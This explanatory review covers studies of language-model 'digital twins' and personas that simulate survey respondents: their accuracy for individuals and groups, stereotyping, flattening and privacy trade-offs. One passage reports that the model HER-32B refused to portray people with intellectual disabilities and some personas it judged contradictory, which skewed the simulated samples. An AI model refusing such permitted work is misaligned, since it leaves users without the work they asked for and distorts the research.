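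| What the model received | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record of earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The difference in accuracy between the full record and demographics alone is 0.002, small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.37). The full record improved the correlation, but only to 0.197, which is weak. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

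Peng and colleagues use an example to explain how the correlation improved while the accuracy didn't. In it, two people of similar background rate their feeling of lacking control as 2 and 4. Twins with only demographics might both answer 3, while twins with the full record might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is wrong by one point, but the second pair correctly shows which person feels less in control. That might be enough for a company that wants to rank customers, but not for someone who wants to know how a particular person feels.

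The researchers varied the set-up to see whether a poor choice of model or format was responsible. They tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the participants' data. The best correlation from any set-up was 0.232. The twins did about equally well when the researchers replaced the separate questionnaire answers with a summary that was about a tenth as long and included trait scores. The details that a score omits probably had little effect on the twins' answers, though they may still matter to the person.

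### Why the two studies disagree

The studies use different measures, so their headline figures aren't comparable. Park and colleagues counted exact matches on the survey, for which random answers score 27%. Random answers score 63% on the Columbia measure, which leaves much less room for improvement. Even so, if personal data helped a lot, the Columbia measure would probably show a difference larger than 0.002.

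The correlations are even less comparable. Peng and colleagues point out that the Stanford team correlated answers across questions within each participant, whereas they themselves correlated answers across participants for each question. Suppose Ana scores 4 for agreeableness and 2 for neuroticism, and Ben scores 5 and 3. If both of their digital twins answer 4 and 2, each twin's answers correlate perfectly with its own person's, because both people score higher on agreeableness. But the twins' identical answers don't reflect that Ben scores higher than Ana on both traits. Most people describe themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so a twin can get a high correlation by the Stanford method just by giving the average person's answers.

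The newer model probably explains little of the difference. Stanford's interview-based twins matched 68.85% of survey answers when run on GPT-4o in 2024 and 69.4% when run on Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026, although the later test used fewer questions. Columbia's comparison of models also found only modest differences. The interviews can't be the main reason either, since Stanford's twins did as well with survey answers alone.

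The most likely reason for the low correlations is that the questions had little to do with the material used to build the personas. Personality tests and logic problems reveal less about whether someone will share a particular article than views on abortion and religion reveal about their other political attitudes. Results from Toubia and colleagues, who built Twin-2K-500, provide some evidence for this. In an earlier test on well-known experiments, their twins were 72% accurate, or 88% as accurate as people repeating their own answers in a retest. The low correlations appeared when the team asked the same people about new subjects. The twins may also have done better on the earlier test because the model's training data included descriptions of those experiments.

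Park and colleagues repeated one of the Columbia tests on their own participants and got the opposite result. The test compares a twin's answers with those of its source person and those of the same model given no information about anyone. In the Columbia study, twins with the full record were closer to the uninformed model. The Stanford twins built from interviews and surveys were closer to their source person, agreeing with the person on 73% of answers and with the uninformed model on 64%. Stanford's demographic twins were closer to the uninformed model, agreeing with it on 75% of answers and with the person on 61%. So a twin can be more like its source person than like the model's default, but rich data alone doesn't guarantee it.

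Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same people an interview and a questionnaire, then testing both kinds of twin on familiar and unfamiliar questions with both sets of measures. Until someone does, it would be a mistake to treat either team's figures as the accuracy of digital twins in general.

### Predicting answers given later

Both teams collected the persona material and the test answers fairly close together in time. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used the LISS panel, which has surveyed the same Dutch households repeatedly. The study built personas from answers given before 2023 and tested them on answers from 2023 onwards. Each test covered 500 people.

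When the personas answered the panel's regular questions, on subjects such as health, work and politics, the best version exactly matched 53.6% of people's answers. A model with no personal information matched 47.8%, and the best persona with only background details, such as age and income, matched 51.5%. Years of earlier answers added only about two percentage points. Personal information helped more clearly at the group level, measured by the distance between the simulated and real distributions of answers, where 0 means identical. The model without personal information scored 0.530, while the best personas scored 0.365 with background details alone and 0.301 with earlier answers as well.

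Personas can give a more accurate picture of a group without being right about individuals. If 30 of 100 people oppose a policy and 30 of their personas do too, the total is correct, but those 30 personas may belong to people who don't oppose it. Jia and colleagues also clustered respondents and personas separately by their answers. The two sets of clusters had almost nothing in common, so the personas did not preserve which people resembled one another.

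The personas were most accurate on questions with few possible answers and little disagreement, and least accurate on questions with varied answers. They were also more accurate for people whose answers were common than for people with rare patterns of answers. A high average accuracy is therefore limited evidence that any one person's persona is accurate. People with unusual opinions have the most to gain from being represented accurately, but their personas are the most likely to be wrong.

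The personas came closer to the real distributions on family, politics and religion than on leisure, personality and social integration. Jia and colleagues suggest that answers about family and politics are more stable or easier to infer from background details. How lonely or included a person feels depends more on experiences that a background questionnaire doesn't cover.

### Choices are harder to predict than opinions

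The Stanford participants also played economic games for real money, such as the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum to share with somebody else. Adding the interview and surveys did not make the twins better at predicting these choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average error was 0.27 with demographics, 0.28 with the interview and 0.29 with the interview and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The participants' own choices differed by an average of 0.21 between the two occasions, so there was room for better predictions.

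Park and colleagues suggest that an interview shows how people see themselves and which values they express, but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. The twins also tended to choose the option that earned the most money, whereas many people share or cooperate even when they earn less by doing so. Adding interviews and surveys did not measurably reduce this tendency.

In other experiments, twins were also more rational or knowledgeable than people. Zhang and Ma gave twins a classic test of anchoring, in which people see an arbitrary number before estimating how many countries are in Africa. People's estimates usually drift towards that number. Twins based on three of the models gave the correct answer, 54, in 93% to almost 100% of cases. In another task, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine because they would rather risk harm from doing nothing than from acting.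 For five of the models, between 0.2% and 9.4% of the twins refused.

A faithful persona has to make the same mistakes as the person it represents. Newer models may get better at this, though progress is uneven. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of the 16 effects that Zhang and Ma looked for, while the other five models reproduced between five and seven.

Su and colleagues tested whether GPT-5 could use an interview to predict how a person chooses between competing values. They interviewed 46 people for about an hour each, then asked them 25 questions about everyday dilemmas with no correct answer, adapted from experiments such as the trolley problem. GPT-5 scored 40.0% when given the whole interview and 39.2% when given no information about the person. Predicting the most popular answer among the other participants scored 40.7%. The sample is too small to rule out a slight benefit from the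 interview, but an improvement of more than about three percentage points is unlikely.

The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 look for the causes of 453 of the wrong predictions. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. In a separate check, Claude read the transcripts without seeing anyone's answers and found relevant evidence in 52% of cases. In those cases, the option favoured by the evidence matched the person's choice 35% of the time, while the most popular answer matched it 48% of the time.

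The interviews did contain information about personality. GPT-5 named the participant's Myers-Briggs type, one of 16 in a popular classification, within two guesses 54% of the time when the transcript included follow-up questions adapted to the person, and 33% of the time when it didn't. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews elicit "traits, not decision policies". For example, someone may sincerely say that she values both loyalty and honesty without revealing whether she would report a friend who cheated.

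This may be consistent with the Stanford survey results. Many survey questions are about circumstances or general attitudes, and life stories contain clues to both. A dilemma requires a choice between two values in a specific situation, and people seldom say which they would choose unless asked. Su and colleagues suggest that interviewers ask about past choices between similar values. Their own fixed follow-up questions, including one about a forced compromise, did not improve the predictions, so such questions would need to be closer to the decisions the twin is meant to predict.

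### Reasons and changes of mind

Researchers can test whether a model has captured someone's reasons by changing the circumstances and checking whether it predicts the person's reaction. Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) did this in *HugAgent* with 54 people and three topics: healthcare, surveillance cameras and planning rules for housing. Participants rated their support for a policy from 1 to 10 and explained their thinking to a chatbot. They also said how a new fact would change their view, for example if cameras kept footage for only two days. They then rated how much reasons such as privacy or freedom mattered to that view.

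Models then attempted two tasks. The first was to infer a current belief, such as whether the person thinks more reliable technology would increase support for cameras. The second was to predict the person's new level of support and the weight of each reason after the change. For the second task, near misses counted as correct, within one point on a five-point scale or two points on a ten-point scale. GPT-4o's results show how much the choice of material mattered:

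| What GPT-4o received | Current beliefs | Beliefs after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| The person's answers on the same subject | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| The person's answers on another subject | 58.6% | 44.6% |
| People's own retest | 84.8% | 85.7% |

Personal material helped a great deal with questions on the same subject, but on another subject it was no better than demographics for inferring current beliefs and only slightly better for predicting changes. If the model had learned how someone weighs freedom against safety, some of that should have carried over from cameras to healthcare. Li and colleagues conclude that the models match related statements within a subject and don't learn how the person reasons.

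The best models came within about seven points of people's own consistency on retest when predicting current beliefs, but fell 17 points short when predicting changed ones. Most errors came from failing to predict that a person would change their mind at all. On healthcare, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a view would change only 49% of the time, but it got the direction of change right 89% of the time. Longer transcripts did little to help.

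The retest figures come from only 13 people, so they are approximate. The reasons are also uncertain, because Li and colleagues had to rely on what participants said. People sometimes find a justification after they have made up their minds, and a twin could reproduce that justification perfectly while missing what actually led to the decision. A correct prediction of how someone reacts to new facts is therefore better evidence than a convincing explanation in that person's style.

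### When others trust the persona over the person

An inaccurate twin does the most harm when people believe it over the person it represents. Bonagiri and colleagues call this an "epistemic authority shift", in which the model replaces the person's own account as the accepted source of knowledge about them. In their hypothetical clinic, Diego says that involving his family would harm him, but the model predicts otherwise. His therapist may then see the disagreement as a symptom the model predicted, when it should be a reason to revise the model. Diego can no longer correct the model by objecting, because each objection seems to confirm it.

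The accuracy tests don't support the therapist's view, because researchers measured accuracy against the person's own answers. By that standard, a twin that contradicts Diego about what he currently thinks has made an error. High accuracy on other questions doesn't show that the twin's answer describes his thinking better than his own answer does.

People often predict their own behaviour badly. A patient who promises to take his medication every day may have a long record of missing doses, and a model with access to that record could predict better than he can whether he will take it. But predicting what Diego will do would not make the model an authority on what he thinks now, or on whether his family should be involved. He could accept that their involvement would improve his chances of recovery and still refuse it.

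A user who asks a twin many questions is likely to get some false answers. If the twin is right 72.8% of the time, as in the best Stanford result, and its errors are independent, the chance that ten answers are all correct is 0.728¹⁰, or about 4%. Two or three of the ten are probably wrong, and nothing in the fluent, first-person replies marks which ones.

Some false predictions become true because people act on them. Bonagiri and colleagues give two invented examples. In the first, a model might predict that Diego will withdraw from therapy. His clinicians become cautious with him, he trusts them less, and he withdraws. The prediction would then be recorded as correct. In the second, a simulated twin drafts Maya's work messages and softens them because it wrongly models her as conciliatory. Her colleagues come to see her as conciliatory, and the softened messages become new training data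 for the twin.

A twin goes out of date as the person it represents changes, even if it was accurate at first, and telling the model today's date is unlikely to fix this. Zhang and Ma tested twins against answers people gave at different stages of the pandemic. For three of the four models, adding the date or a description of current events changed accuracy by half a percentage point or less, although the models usually recognised the information. Events affect people differently, so the builder needs new material from the person. The HugAgent results suggest a further risk, because models tend to predict that people's views will stay the same even when given a reason for a change. If Diego once welcomed his family's help and now objects to it, his objection may be the only sign that his twin is out of date.

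## How personas stereotype groups

Personas can misrepresent groups as well as individuals, often by relying on stereotypes. A stereotype is a generalisation about a social group, such as the idea that old people dislike technology. Some generalisations have a statistical basis, so personas that ignored every difference between groups would also misrepresent people. A fair set of simulated pensioners would dislike banking apps about as often as real pensioners do, and for similar reasons.

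### Five ways to get a group wrong

| Fault | What goes wrong | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Misportrayal | A persona answers for a group as outsiders imagine it, not as its members describe themselves | A simulated blind man talks about missing sunsets, while real blind people talk about websites that don't work with their screen readers |
| Flattening | The personas are more alike than the members of the group | Every simulated pensioner dislikes banking apps, though some real pensioners prefer them |
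| Caricature | A persona exaggerates what sets the group apart until that crowds out the subject | A simulated vegan answers a question about car insurance with remarks on animal welfare |
| Essentialism | Someone treats an identity as fixing a person's views | A manager ignores what a female customer asks for because "women prefer" something else |
| Unequal accuracy | Personas are right more often for some groups than for others | Twins match 75% of graduates' answers but only 65% of the answers of people who left school at 16 |

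These faults often occur together, but not always. Ten simulated blind men might give ten different answers that are all sighted people's guesses about what blind men would say, which is misportrayal without flattening. Ten simulated pensioners might all give the most common answer among pensioners, in words that pensioners would use, which is flattening without misportrayal. A caricature needs some truth in it, such as vegans' tendency to care about animals. Unequal accuracy can occur without any stereotype, because a model may make more random errors about people it has less data on.

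More accurate personas can't remove essentialism, because it is an assumption about what the answers mean. Suppose 70% of a group supports a policy and 70% of its personas do too. A user might still conclude that members support the policy because of who they are, and always will, but the survey didn't show that. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) warns that survey results for a group are "not fixed properties of identities or predictions about individuals".

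There is also direct evidence that demographic identity leaves much of a person's opinion undetermined. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht et al., 2026) cites an earlier comparison in which agreement between people with the same basic demographics was around 0.5, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### What flattening looks like in numbers

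Suppose ten members of a group and ten personas of that group rate the statement "I would be happy to see my doctor by video" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| | Answers | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Personas | 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 1.00 |

The personas and the members have the same average, but six personas are neutral, compared with two members, and half as many personas as members strongly disagree. The standard deviation measures spread and is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The personas' standard deviation is 0.71 times the members'.

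That is close to what Park and colleagues measured on the General Social Survey in their November 2026 revision. They compared twins with demographic prompts, twins with both the interview and survey answers, and the participants themselves:

| Measure | Demographic prompt | Interview and surveys | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to participants | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
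| Average correlation between pairs of answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Error in the average answer, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |

The correlations show that the twins' opinions were too consistent. Knowing that a participant was conservative only weakly predicted that person's view on a typical question, but it predicted a demographic twin's view much better. Twins with richer data were closer to the participants on all four measures but did not match them.

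The spread in the table covers the whole sample. Among people who share an ideology, the flattening was probably worse, because part of the twins' limited spread came from exaggerated differences between liberals and conservatives. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variance (the squared standard deviation) that goes with ideology. Removing that share leaves a rough estimate of the spread among demographic twins of the same ideology, again relative to people:

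√(0.70² × (1 − 0.57²) ÷ (1 − 0.26²)) ≈ 0.60

The same calculation gives 0.83 for twins with interviews and surveys. It applies averages over many questions, so neither figure is exact.

When each persona gives the most likely answer for its group, the simulation can both exaggerate differences between groups and hide disagreement within them. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a proposal. If each persona gives its party's most likely answer, all the simulated Democrats will support the proposal and none of the simulated Republicans will, so a gap of 30 percentage points becomes one of 100. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith et al., 2026), part of a Pew Research Center study of simulated polls, found a milder version of both effects. The simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look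 nearly universal.

Giving personas more personal data does not reliably make their answers as varied as people's. In a Columbia study by Peng and colleagues, digital twins given the full record still varied less in their answers than people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

### Testing whether a model answers like an outsider

The main experiment on misportrayal tested whether a model playing a member of a group answers more like the group's members or like outsiders imitating them. It appears in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025. The researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States and covered 16 identities: three racial groups, three genders, four combinations of race and gender, three generations, and three categories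 based on disability.

Some participants answered as themselves and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers also told GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored to speak as someone with each identity. They collected 100 free-text answers for each group and source. Software converted the answers into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lay close together. It then measured whether the models' answers were closer to those of members or of imitators. The researchers used six measures because any one can mislead. They also deleted phrases such as "Black person" so that merely mentioning the identity wouldn't affect the result.

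One question was what it is like to have the identity in American society today. Six measures and four models gave 24 tests for each group. The models were significantly closer to the imitators in 23 tests for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On two political questions, with 48 tests per group, they were closer to the imitators in 32 for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired vision, 27 for Generation Z and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. When the task was to judge whether a message was offensive, or to reword one more positively, identity made little difference to the answers and the researchers found no misportrayal.

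When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration while playing a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", as though poor sight were the main influence on that person's politics.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cause is the text models learn from. People seldom state their race or disability when writing about something else, so a phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from somebody writing about blind people. This would also explain the result for White people. White Americans rarely remark on their own race, so much of the text that mentions whiteness may come from people of other races.

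For every group, the models' answers to each question also varied less than people's on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 attempts by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically fell into only three. When simulating non-binary people, the models often described the same difficulty, that others ignore their pronouns. One non-binary human participant explained that they use both "he" and "they", and another wrote about misconceptions over who "qualifies" as non-binary.

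The researchers attribute flattening to training that rewards the most likely text, but this explanation is incomplete. In basic training, the penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to what the writer wrote. Suppose 60% of writers say yes and 40% say no. A model that gives "yes" a 60% probability has an average penalty of 0.67, while one that gives it 95% averages 1.23. Basic training therefore rewards a model for preserving disagreement. The later training that makes it a helpful assistant is a more likely cause, because it favours a single best answer. Fröhling and colleagues cite evidence that models with this later training do best on questions most people answer the same way, while models without it do best on questions that divide people.

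### Remedies that helped a little

Wang and colleagues replaced the label "Black man" with names common mainly among Black men, such as Darnell Pierre. Names accompany what people write about themselves more often than racial labels do. The names usually brought the models' answers closer to those of Black men and women, but did not make them match, and Llama 2 was an exception for Black men. They helped less with White men and women. Names also can't replace every label, since no surname indicates that someone is blind or non-binary. Fröhling and colleagues cite another study in which stating the attributes worked better than leaving the model to infer them from a name, so whether names help may depend on the task.

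To counter flattening, the researchers raised GPT-4's temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. At the highest value they tried, the wording became as varied as people's, but only because GPT-4 had begun to write nonsense. Its answers still varied less than people's on the measures of meaning, so the added randomness had not produced the missing opinions.

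Some users mention identities to get a wider range of ideas, for example about how people might misuse an app, rather than to represent a group. Wang and colleagues compared demographic identities with astrological signs, Myers-Briggs types, political leanings and short invented biographies for this purpose. Sensitive identities weren't necessary to get the widest range of answers from any model. The biographies, which included ordinary details such as a cat named George, produced the widest range on three of the four models.

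Demographic labels introduced clichés without adding variety, which is a strong reason not to use them in brainstorming. When GPT-4 replied to a friend's post as a Black woman, its openings included "Hey girl!" and "Oh, honey", while as a White man it wrote "Hey buddy".

### Caricature in 2023 and in newer models

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023), an earlier Stanford study, showed how GPT-4 exaggerates. It defines a caricature by two properties, individuation and exaggeration. A persona is individuated if a reader can tell its answer from a neutral person's, and exaggerated if features associated with its identity displace a proper response to the topic. Individuation alone is harmless, since groups do differ on some subjects.

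They measured exaggeration by comparing three kinds of text:

exaggeration = (*s* − *s*₀) ÷ (*s*₁ − *s*₀)

Here *s* measures how far the persona's answer leans towards the language of its identity and away from the language of the topic. The value *s*₀ is the same measure for an unspecified "person" discussing that topic, and *s*₁ is for the persona speaking without any topic. A score of 0 means that the persona stays on topic as well as the unspecified person does, and a score of 1 means that it leans towards its identity as much as it would with no topic at all.

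The researchers had GPT-4 write forum posts as 15 personas. Non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest exaggeration scores, while men and women had the lowest. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones. When the topic was computers and electronics, for example, the simulated non-binary person wrote about identity-related issues while the neutral person wrote about computers. A narrow question gives the model more to write about, so asking one is an easy precaution against caricature.

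Posts with low scores can still contain stereotypes. GPT-4's posts as a woman scored low, but one written without a set topic praised a new vacuum cleaner for making cleaning easier. The other personas' posts did not focus on housework in the same way.

Stereotypes can also be flattering. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 self-descriptions for combinations of race and gender. They compared some of these with descriptions written by Black and White Americans, using lists of words that earlier research had linked to racial stereotypes. The models used more of these words than the people did, but only neutral or positive-sounding ones such as "tall" and "athletic", never "lazy" or "violent". One simulated Black woman spoke of her "unspoken strength and resilience", while a simulated White man described pale skin that reddens in the sun.

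Praise of this kind is easy to overlook because no single sentence is insulting. But if nearly every simulated Black woman is strong and resilient, a health service that consults these personas may underestimate how many Black women want help. Word lists are also an imperfect test for stereotypes. GPT-3.5's White personas contained more words from the list of stereotypes about Black people than its Black personas did, because the list includes words like "tall" that also describe many White people.

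Newer models can still have these faults. When Park and colleagues compared two models, the older GPT-4o showed little loss of spread with demographic prompts, while Claude Opus 5.5 produced the figure of 0.70. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that more specific personas did not reliably behave more like the people they described. Models also simulated some combinations of attributes much better than others with the same number of attributes.

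*The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) examined how distinct personas are from one another. Four open-weight models introduced themselves three times as each persona. On average, between 33% and 51% of the variation in features such as vocabulary and emotional words came from differences between the personas. The rest came from differences between attempts at the same persona.

Training a model to avoid stereotypes can also make a simulated sample more stereotypical. One model in that study, HER-32B, sometimes refused to introduce itself as a person with an intellectual disability, citing a policy against demeaning portrayals of vulnerable groups. It also refused some personas whose attributes it treated as contradictory. The sample would then lack some disabled people and some people who don't fit expectations, so the remaining personas would look more typical than the population.

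### Whether a twin follows the person or the stereotype

A twin based on a real person could avoid the stereotype if the model used what that person said. Park and colleagues tested this by calculating how much more often each twin's answers matched those of its source person than those of a demographic twin. Questions on which the person and the demographic twin gave the same answer cancel out, so the result depends only on questions where the person's answer differed from the one predicted for people like them.

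Twins built from a short paragraph participants wrote about themselves agreed with the demographic prediction more often than with the person, by 15.6 percentage points. With the interview and survey answers, the twins agreed more often with the person, by 3.6 points. Using a person's own words therefore does not by itself prevent stereotyping. A short self-description may leave out so much that the model fills the gaps with generalizations about the group.

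The margin of 3.6 points is small. Demographic twins matched about 60% of people's answers, so a person would differ from the stereotyped prediction on about 40 of 100 questions. If, hypothetically, a twin matched the person on 20 of those 40, the stereotype on 16 and neither on 4, its margin would be 4 points. Even the best-informed twins probably gave the stereotyped answer on many questions where it was wrong.

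The Columbia twins did worse, answering more like demographic twins than like the people they were based on. On a scale from 0 to 1, their answers differed by an average of 0.132 from the demographic twins' answers and 0.252 from the people's. As with individual accuracy, this may be because the new questions had little to do with the answers in the twins' prompts.

Fine-tuning gives more encouraging results. Across the eight distortions that Park and colleagues measured, including those in the table above, adding interviews and surveys to the prompt closed a median of 53.5% of the gap between demographic twins and people. An open-weight model trained on the same material and on other participants' answers to the target questions closed 69%. The trained model still needed information about the person, since it closed only 28% when given demographics alone.

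### Gaps in accuracy between groups

Park and colleagues measured unequal accuracy by calculating how often the twins matched each group's answers, then subtracting the lowest rate from the highest. If the twins match 74% of liberals' answers, 71% of moderates' and 68% of conservatives', the gap is 6 percentage points.

| Groups compared by | Demographic prompt | Interview and surveys | People's own retest |
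|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology | 7.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Religious attendance | 2.7 | 3.9 | Not given |

The retest column matters because some groups repeat their own answers less consistently than others. Combined data brought the gaps for ideology and education down to the retest level or below it. The income gap was no larger than the retest gap even with demographics alone, while the gap for religious attendance grew. Interviews alone reduced the ideology gap only to 6.9 points, a change that could be due to chance. The gender gap never exceeded 0.8 points.

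For race, interviews alone significantly widened the accuracy gap, from about 1.8 to 3.6 points. This contradicts the 2024 version of the study, which reported that interviews narrowed it. Accuracy still rose for every racial group, though by different amounts. The average was 60.4% with demographics and 69.4% with interviews, so with gaps of this size, no group can have been above about 62% with demographics or below about 66% with interviews.

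The comparison by education is weak for people who had not finished high school. They made up only 2.3% of the Stanford sample, about 24 people, when the target was 10.6%. Twins may be less accurate for these people than the table suggests, but the sample probably has too few of them to show it.

Peng and colleagues found that the Columbia twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views or moderate religious attendance. They trained a statistical model to predict each twin's accuracy from its source person's demographic answers, then varied one characteristic at a time. Flattening may explain part of the result for moderates, because answers that stay near the middle of the scale will be closer to a moderate person's answers than to those of someone with strong views.

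Twins can also predict individuals equally well in two groups and still misrepresent one group as a whole. Suppose the twins are wrong about 30 of 100 people in each group on a yes-or-no question. In one group, 15 errors go in each direction, so they cancel out and the total is correct. In the other, all 30 errors turn a "no" into a "yes", so support looks 30 points higher than it is.

Exaggerated political views on both sides may help reconcile the small Stanford gaps with Pew's results. In the main report on the simulated polls, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), Smith and colleagues found that digital twins were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. The Pew Research Center says that studies of this kind have generally found Republican views harder to represent than Democratic ones. Park and colleagues found almost no overall lean towards either side,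 but if simulated conservatives were too conservative and simulated liberals too liberal, the errors would cancel out in the average.

### When a group average is good enough

Defenders of demographic personas can reply that many users don't need to simulate individuals. A council choosing between two leaflets needs to know which one pensioners prefer on average, and opinion polls report averages too. Personas based on age and sex also don't reveal anyone's life story. If the simulated average is right, it may not seem to matter that the personas are too alike.

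The reply is sound for some decisions, but the averages are less reliable than it requires. On the Columbia outcomes, the twins' average missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues calculate is roughly the error from asking ten random people. By the same calculation, the Stanford twins with interviews and surveys were about as accurate as a sample of 40 people. A larger sample of people gives a more precise average, but adding more twins wouldn't help because they share the same errors.

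Accuracy also depends on the question. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports on simulated polls for Verasight, a survey company with a commercial interest in the answer. The twins came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in congressional elections. On newer or less prominent questions, they were wrong by up to 12.8 points. The simulated average was therefore most accurate on questions for which many real polls had already been published.

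Even a perfect average can mislead if the decision concerns people far from it. Suppose a bank wants to know how many customers would be unable to use a new app, and these are the people more than two standard deviations below average in confidence with technology. If confidence follows a bell curve, they make up 2.3% of customers, or about 230 in 10,000. A simulated sample of 10,000 would contain only about 20 of them if its standard deviation were 0.70 times the real one, and about 110 if it were 0.87 times. The bank might close its telephone line because hardly any simulated customers needed it.

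A simulated average is most defensible when the decision is easy to reverse, people near the middle of the group matter most, and someone will soon check the result with real members of the group. All three conditions hold when choosing which leaflet to test first, but none holds when deciding whether to close the telephone line.

### Who bears the cost of a stereotyped answer

A persona that stereotypes a group mainly harms members who took no part in any study and whose needs differ from the stereotype, while the person it was based on is often unharmed. For example, a clinic that relied on simulated non-binary patients might redesign its forms around "they" and still get some real patients' pronouns wrong.

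Misrepresenting a group can direct money to what outsiders want for it. Wang and colleagues describe how carers and relatives have often spoken for autistic people and favoured medical treatment, while autistic people's own preference for accommodations and less stigma received less attention. A persona of an autistic person based mostly on relatives' writing would present the relatives' priorities as its own. An official reading its answers would have little reason to suspect that they reflected someone else's view.

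Small groups within larger ones are especially likely to be misrepresented. If a transport authority consults a hundred simulated women and the model portrays women as White by default, Black women's experiences may not appear, even though the sample seems to represent women. People who seldom write online face a similar problem because the model's training data contains little that they wrote.

Exaggerated differences can also mislead people outside the group. Campaign staff who believe nearly all their opponents hold an extreme view may stop trying to persuade them, and readers of a simulated poll may think they have nothing in common with neighbours who vote differently.

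Other errors affect almost everyone but harm some people more. The Columbia twins were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than the people they were modeled on, and considered targeted advertising less intrusive. An employer that tested a recruitment system on such twins could conclude that applicants wouldn't mind it. Applicants whom the system assesses poorly have the most to lose, and they might not learn that the employer had tested it only on simulations.

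The harm depends on the question as well as the error. Wang and colleagues consider it worst to simulate answers to questions such as what it is like to be a woman in America, because the answer's authority comes from the speaker being a woman. They see less harm in using personas to label offensive messages, where they found little misportrayal, and least in using them to suggest extra possibilities. That ranking is sensible for a single answer, but scale matters too. A company could use millions of biased labels to train a filter that removes posts written in African American English.

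## Whether less personal data can still give a fair persona

The details that stop a persona from repeating a stereotype are often the ones that identify the person it is based on. A hypothetical example is a 72-year-old Korean-born woman who runs a cattle ranch in Montana. A model given only her age, sex and race must guess her opinions from what it learned about older Asian women, and it will probably get her views on grazing rights wrong. Mentioning the ranch would help the model predict those views, but it would also let anyone in her county identify her.

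Overcoming the stereotype seems to take a lot of personal data. In the Stanford stereotype test, Park and colleagues found that twins were closer to the person than to the demographic prediction only when they were built from both the interview and the survey answers. Twins built from just one of the two were still slightly closer to the demographic prediction. However, details vary greatly in how much they help a model and how much they reveal, so a builder may be able to use less data without losing much.

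### Why small groups face the hardest choice

The Stanford sample included 53 people who identified as Asian. Splitting them by sex, four regions and five age bands gives 40 combinations, with an average of 1.3 people in each. The table applies the same split to other groups. Its last column assumes that people fall into the 40 combinations at random with equal probability, so it is only a rough guide.

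| Participants who identified as | People | Average per combination | Share with a combination to themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 833 | 20.8 | 0% |
| Black | 154 | 3.9 | 2% |
| Asian | 53 | 1.3 | 27% |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 5 | 0.1 | 90% |

If someone knows that an Asian colleague took part, and knows her sex, region and age, there is about a one-in-four chance that only one record matches. They could then read the rest of her record. A White participant would typically share their combination of race, sex, region and age with about 20 others.

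K-anonymity requires a minimum number of people to share each combination of traits, so small groups lose more detail. With a minimum of five, the White participants can have up to 166 combinations and the Asian participants no more than 10. The publisher would have to merge most of the Asian participants' regions or age bands, leaving a model with little information about them besides the label "Asian".

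The fairness of personas is also harder to check for a small group. With 53 people, the margin of error on an evenly split yes-or-no question is about 13 percentage points. Park and colleagues compared accuracy across three racial groups (White, Black and other), so their published race gap doesn't show how well the twins represented Asian participants.

### How much of an interview a persona needs

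Park and colleagues also tested twins with reduced versions of the interview. In one test they removed 80% of each transcript at random. In another, a language model turned the transcript into bullet points that kept the facts but dropped the speaker's wording.

| What the model received | Survey answers that matched | Big Five correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic prompt | 60.4% | 0.73 |
| Participant's own short paragraph | 59.7% | 0.75 |
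| Random fifth of the interview | 67.1% | 0.80 |
| Bullet-point summary | 68.7% | 0.82 |
| Full interview | 69.4% | 0.83 |

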